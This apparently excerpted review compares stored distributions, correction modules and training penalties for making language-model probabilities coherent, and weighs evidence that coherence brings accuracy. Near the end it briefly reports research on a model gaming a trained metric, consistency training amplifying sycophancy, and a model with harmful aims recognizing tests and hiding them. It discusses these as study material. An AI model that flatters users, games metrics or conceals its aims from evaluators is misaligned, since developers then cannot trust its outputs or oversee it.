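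Training was less stable at 7 billion parameters. It reduced the bettor's profit from negation from 0.118 to zero, and the profit across formats from 0.059 to 0.030, but one of the four runs fell to 51% accuracy on facts and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. Dragonevskiy had reused the settings from the smaller model. He then halved the weight on the bettor's profit in two new runs and raised the weight on the scoring term from 0.5 to 0.8 in two others, and all four stayed accurate. This suggests that each model size needs its own tuning, but two runs per setting are too few to show that tuning is enough.

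The scoring term applied only to claims about settled facts, such as which city is a country's capital. The best credence in each claim is 0 or 1, so the experiments don't show whether this training would produce good probabilities for uncertain events. Forecasting questions are better suited to teaching that.

### An objective that only one distribution satisfies

Every coherent distribution satisfies a consistency penalty, including useless ones. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from Yoshua Bengio's organization LawZero, proposes an objective that only one distribution can satisfy. This is a design requirement for "Scientist AI", a system that would predict the world without having goals of its own. The system starts from a prior distribution P₀ over the truth of a vast number of statements. Conditioning on a dataset D gives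 the posterior P₀(· | D). The training objective J must be zero if the predictor's answers match this posterior on every question, and above zero otherwise. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would then have a positive loss unless the posterior were also 0.5 on every question.

The dataset would also record that the first author asserted the claim and the second denied it, and would treat the truth of the claim as a separate, unobserved statement. The style of the texts could then help identify the authors without changing the meaning of a question about the world. If the authors were equally trustworthy and there was no other evidence, the claim would have a probability of 0.5. But two wordings of a claim would still be two statements in this system, so the predictor would have to learn that they are equivalent.

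Scientist AI trains a neural network to approximate a Bayesian posterior. The posterior is coherent because it is a single distribution, but the network returns a number for each question, and Bengio and colleagues say that in practice it will never represent a consistent distribution exactly. Its coherence therefore has to be learned in training.

The system could answer a question directly or by averaging over unobserved statements that might explain the evidence. A component called the Explainer would propose these statements, and the predictor would estimate their probabilities. For the factory, the Explainer might propose "the Gazette is careful". If the predictor used the same probabilities as the Bayesian network, averaging would give a 0.325 chance of closure, which would conflict with a direct answer of 0.4.

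Averaging can improve an answer, but it doesn't guarantee coherence either. Suppose the predictor puts the chance that the factory stays open at 0.9 if the Gazette is careful and, mistakenly, at 0.7 if it is careless. It gives the first case a probability of 0.25, so the weighted average is 0.75. The mistake carries over into this average, and the probabilities of closing and staying open add up to 1.075. Drawing a limited number of random samples would add some noise, and using different explanatory statements for different questions could create further conflicts.

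Bengio and colleagues require that training never reward a prediction for its effects on the world, since that could teach the system to steer events. Chandak and colleagues used questions about past news, which don't obviously break this rule, because the model's forecasts couldn't have changed the outcomes.

Most of the system remains to be built. Bengio and colleagues specify what J must achieve but give no algorithm for computing it, and the exact posterior is generally too hard to calculate. They also only list requirements for the program that would separate facts from reported claims. Their argument for accuracy assumes that training converges to the posterior as computing power grows, and they report no experiments. The full design wouldn't start from an existing language model, but they suggest that fine-tuning one with the new objective and data could be an early test.

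## Which approach works better, and does coherence bring accuracy?

Researchers have rarely tested structural and learned coherence on the same task. The clearest comparisons come from problems where someone can write down every rule in advance, and the structural approach has done better on those.

### When the rules are known

Ahmed and colleagues compared their semantic probabilistic layer with an older training penalty called semantic loss. Both use Z, the total probability that a network gives to the permitted combinations of labels, which was 0.68 in the cat, dog and animal example. The layer divides by Z, while semantic loss adds −ln Z (0.39 in the example) to the training objective. The penalty pushes Z towards 1 but doesn't guarantee that Z reaches it.

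| | Correct path, 4 × 4 grid | Correct path, Warcraft maps | Valid path, Warcraft maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.6% | 55% | 57% |
| Semantic loss | 28.5% | 59% | 61% |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 37.6% | 78% | 100% |

The layer probably improved accuracy because its rules contain information about the answer. A path that crosses a missing connection can't be correct, so ruling it out leaves more probability for the correct path. The rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1 doesn't help in this way, because it holds whichever of them is true.

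These results date from 2022 and concern small networks. Pres and colleagues warn that hand-designed structure has often brought limited gains compared with scale, and that more general architectures have often made it obsolete. This is a good reason not to replace a language model with a specialized one, but a weaker reason not to add a layer or a correction module, since a larger model can still give a forbidden answer.

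BeliefBank and ConCoRD use a solver to correct a language model's answers. Calanzone and colleagues (2024) instead trained language models with a loss tied to a fixed set of facts and rules. Their models became more consistent, even on similar facts outside the training set, and needed no solver when answering. A solver, however, can apply a new rule as soon as someone adds it, whereas a trained model needs more training.

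An exact rule can also be too strict. Suppose a health agency forecasts hospital admissions for each region and for the whole country. If the national figure is the regional total, the forecasts should add up exactly. But if the national figure comes from a separate reporting system that misses some hospitals, forecasts that add up can't match both sets of records. A penalty for not adding up can allow for the difference.

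### Correcting a model or training it

Dragonevskiy compared training with a correction that requires no training. He replaced the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's credences in 206 pairs of related claims with the nearest coherent ones. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs made of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases. The model trained with the bettor and the scoring term answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for a control trained on facts alone.

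The scores of 0.848 for training and 0.612 for projection do not show that training works better, because they come from different sets of questions and the model corrected by projection had never trained on facts. Accuracy on the factual questions was only 0.553 before any training. The control reached 0.832 with ordinary training on facts, so that training accounts for nearly all of the rise to 0.848.

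Comparing each method with its own baseline is better. Projection gained 8.5 points on negation and lost about 3 on paraphrases, while the bettor and scoring term together gained 1.6 points. That gain is smaller than the typical variation between runs, about 3 points. The loss on paraphrases is also weak evidence, because the test had only 412 claims in total and 3 points is at most 13 answers. A fairer test would apply projection to the control model and score both methods on the same facts, but Dragonevskiy didn't run one.

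### A better score with fewer right answers

The theorem about projection guarantees that the total Brier score of each pair improves, whatever the truth, but the number of correct yes-or-no answers can still fall. For example, if a claim is true and a model gives it a credence of 0.55 under one wording and 0.35 under another, projection moves both to 0.45. This lowers the total Brier score from 0.625 to 0.605. But if a credence above 0.5 counts as "yes", the model goes from one right answer to none.

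When a model answers "yes" under one wording and "no" under the other, exactly one answer is right. Projection gives both wordings the answer whose credence was further from 0.5, so both become right or both become wrong. Negation works in the same way. A model with credences of 0.9 in a claim and 0.7 in its negation says "yes" to both, so one answer is right. Projection changes the credences to 0.6 and 0.4, which makes both answers right if the claim is true and both wrong if it is false.

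Projection therefore produces more right answers only if the model's more confident answer is usually correct. That was true of Dragonevskiy's model for negation, but apparently not for paraphrases. Using the logarithmic distance measure that Hess and Levine describe would not have changed the number of right answers. The module would then average the log-odds of the two credences instead of the credences themselves, but with two wordings both methods always give a credence on the same side of 0.5.

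### Two coherent systems from one model

Designers who build coherence into a system must still choose which of the model's answers to build on. Joy (2026) studied this choice in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, using two models that return probabilities for a list of options. One was Jev, which Li and colleagues also tested, and the other was Laya, a smaller model that anyone can download. The models had to sort short texts into labels that belong to broader categories. One of the three datasets, CLINC150, has 150 labels in ten categories.

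A program can ask the model for the probabilities of all 150 labels at once and add them up within each category (the direct method). Or it can ask for the probability of each category, then for the probability of each label given that category, and multiply the two (the multiplication method). Both methods give a single distribution over the labels, so both are coherent by construction. Yet on CLINC150 the multiplication method was 22.9 percentage points less accurate than the direct method for Jev, and 21.3 points more accurate for Laya. The differences went in the same directions on the other two datasets.

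Laya's documentation cautions against long lists of options, which may explain why shorter lists helped it. But the multiplication method needs 11 questions for each text instead of one, and it could make confidence less reliable. On another dataset, MASSIVE, Laya's accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.046 to 0.124.

Potash's data allow a similar comparison for stronger language models. A system could ignore a model's direct answer and use the law of total probability to calculate one from the model's other answers. Across the seven models, the calculated answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39% to 49% of cases. Using the calculated answer lowered the average error for three models, and only slightly.

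In one case the calculation would have fixed a clear mistake. Potash gave the models records of batteries from two production lines and asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Most of those batteries came from the line whose batteries lasted longer under slow charging, so the rate was too high for batteries in general. DeepSeek's separate answers about the two lines were exactly right, and combining them gives the correct 0.605.

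### Three claims about accuracy

People who say that coherence brings accuracy may mean that coherent models tend to be more accurate, that incoherent answers tend to be wrong, or that making a model coherent makes it more accurate. The evidence for these claims differs considerably.

There is fairly good evidence that coherent models tend to be more accurate forecasters. In addition to the rank correlation of 0.91 that Andrews and Sarkar found, Paleka and colleagues found that consistency predicted forecasting accuracy better than MMLU, a general test of knowledge. On questions from prediction markets, a model's error rate on MMLU had a correlation of 0.55 with its Brier score, while the two overall measures of inconsistency had correlations of 0.62 and 0.85. On questions generated from news articles, the correlations were 0.38 for MMLU and 0.49 and 0.66 for the inconsistency measures.

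Accuracy doesn't rise with every kind of consistency. On the news questions, the more accurate forecasters were somewhat less consistent about negation, with a correlation of −0.36 on the measure based on a bettor's profit. Paleka and colleagues also cite Raj and colleagues (2023), who found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Where consistency and accuracy do rise together, knowledge may cause both. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a model that had memorized what happened would be perfectly coherent.

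Within a single model, incoherent answers also tend to be wrong, as Potash found for all seven models. This is partly unavoidable, since two conflicting answers can't both be right. But the gap between them doesn't show how much of the error is in each. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) makes a similar point about a model whose current prediction differs from the average of its predictions after updating. If the difference is D, a bettor can make a guaranteed profit of up to D/(1 + D) of the model's wealth, or about 9% when D is 0.1. The model's guaranteed loss doesn't imply that either prediction is inaccurate.

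Coherent answers can also be wrong. When the direct and calculated answers in Potash's test differed by no more than 0.1 in log-odds, the direct answers were off by an average of 0.21 to 0.41, depending on the model. Near 50%, that is an error of 5 to 10 percentage points.

Neither of these findings shows that making a model coherent makes it more accurate. The semantic probabilistic layer and ConCoRD improved accuracy, but Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement from their corrections, and the bettor in Dragonevskiy's main experiment made no clear difference to accuracy on facts. Projection guarantees only a better total score, so the answer to the question a user asked may not improve.

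One reason to expect larger gains is that true beliefs all fit together, while errors often conflict. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes an experiment that shows when this helps. Small models trained on a mixture of correct and incorrect mathematics. When all the errors followed one false rule, the models preferred the correct answer to the wrong one only 47% of the time, about the same as guessing. With two false rules the figure was 79%, and with ten it was 90%. (Even with ten rules, the models gave the correct answer only about 39% of the probability, with the rest spread over the various errors.)

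This experiment didn't use a consistency penalty, but a penalty should have the same limitation. It can help remove a false belief that conflicts with many true ones, but it won't remove a set of false beliefs that agree with one another, and can even reinforce them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) proposes predicting whether such training will help by estimating how strongly agreement among a model's answers correlates with the behaviour developers want to avoid. Pres and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that consistency training can amplify sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in models built to study it.

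### Does training spoil the warning sign?

Incoherence is a useful sign of error because developers can measure it without knowing the right answers. Andrews would use the arbitrage profit for both testing and training, but a model trained on a measure may learn to score well on it without improving at what the measure was meant to indicate. Paleka and colleagues warn that this could happen with consistency.

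Coherence and accuracy did not go together in some of Dragonevskiy's runs. In his first experiment with the bettor, the run that did best on chained comparisons had a median profit from negation of 0.006, which made it slightly less coherent than the average of the four runs, two of which did no better than chance. A developer choosing among the four by coherence alone would have had no reason to pick it. The run with 7 billion parameters that lost its accuracy on facts was almost perfectly coherent about negation.

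This shows that we can't use near-zero incoherence after training to tell a good model from a bad one. It's still unclear whether the incoherence that remains in a good model predicts which of its answers are wrong. Potash found his correlations in models that, as far as he knows, had no training of this kind, and Dragonevskiy didn't measure the same correlation in his trained models. Repeating Potash's test on one model before and after training with a consistency penalty would answer the question.

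In the meantime, a developer can leave some rules and wordings out of training and use them only for testing. This should preserve some of the signal, since Dragonevskiy found that a little incoherence returned when he changed the phrase for negation. It won't reveal a model that has become coherent on every wording by giving extreme answers. For that, Dragonevskiy measures how informative each credence p is:

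1 − H(p)/H(0.5), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The score is 0 for a credence of 0.5, about 0.53 for 0.9 and 1 for complete certainty. SmolLM3 scored between 0.34 and 0.48 higher on real facts than on invented people and objects. The largest Qwen model scored close to 1 on almost everything, a warning sign that measuring incoherence alone would not reveal.

A correction module can keep the warning sign if it records the model's original answers. Suppose a model assigns a credence of 0.95 to a claim and 0.95 to its negation. The module returns 0.5 for both, as it would if the model had originally given 0.5 for each. The original sum of 1.9 shows that the model's answers were inconsistent, not just uncertain. A Bayesian network gives no such sign, because all its answers come from the same distribution. Its users can still compare its answers with a language model's direct ones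 and look into any large difference.

### Choosing an approach

The main differences are these:

| | One stored distribution | Correction module | Consistency penalty in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | All exact answers are coherent | Answers corrected together are coherent | None for any particular answer |
| Questions covered | Those about the variables in the model | Those with known logical relations | Any, but less reliably for unfamiliar rules and wordings |
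| Main cost | Building the model, and sometimes very slow calculation | Several questions to the model for each answer | Training and tuning for each model, but no extra cost per answer |
| Typical failure | A wrong probability or a missing variable | A wrong relation, or a confident error that spreads to other answers | Coherent answers that don't track the truth |
| Is the failure visible? | Only by comparison with outcomes or another model | Large corrections are a warning if the module records them | Only by testing accuracy, because incoherence may be near zero |

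A stored distribution suits a fixed set of events whose relations are well understood, such as the possible results of an election or the faults in a machine. Its guarantee of coherence is especially valuable when a program trades on the probabilities, because a single incoherent set of prices can lose money. A stored distribution also lets an engineer check each assumption separately. But an expert has to update the model when the situation changes, for example when a new candidate enters the race.

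Training is more practical for a general chatbot, whose developers can't list the questions in advance. Users often want one quick answer, and asking the model ten related questions each time would be slow and expensive. Training also changes the model, which carries risks that an external module avoids. Pres and colleagues discuss the objection that strong pressure for consistency across many situations could lead a model to form a stable representation of itself. If the model's aims were harmful, this might help it recognize when developers are testing it and hide those aims. They don't consider the objection decisive, partly because a model that describes its own behaviour consistently should be easier to oversee.

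When a user already knows all the related questions, the easiest fix may be to ask them together, which worked well in Andrews and Sarkar's test. A program can still check the answers and correct any remaining errors.

For important forecasts, combining the approaches makes sense. A developer can train the model on questions with known outcomes, which rewards accuracy, and add a consistency penalty if its answers still conflict. A correction module can then fix any remaining conflicts. Methods that improve only calibration are unlikely to be enough, because Matta and colleagues found that common ones left violations of the probability rules unchanged.

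In the election example, suppose training raises the model's third credence from 0.7 to 0.79 and leaves the other two at 0.5 and 0.3. The module then has to move each credence by only about 0.003, compared with 0.033 before training. If it later has to move them by 0.1, someone should check the original answers before relying on the corrected ones.
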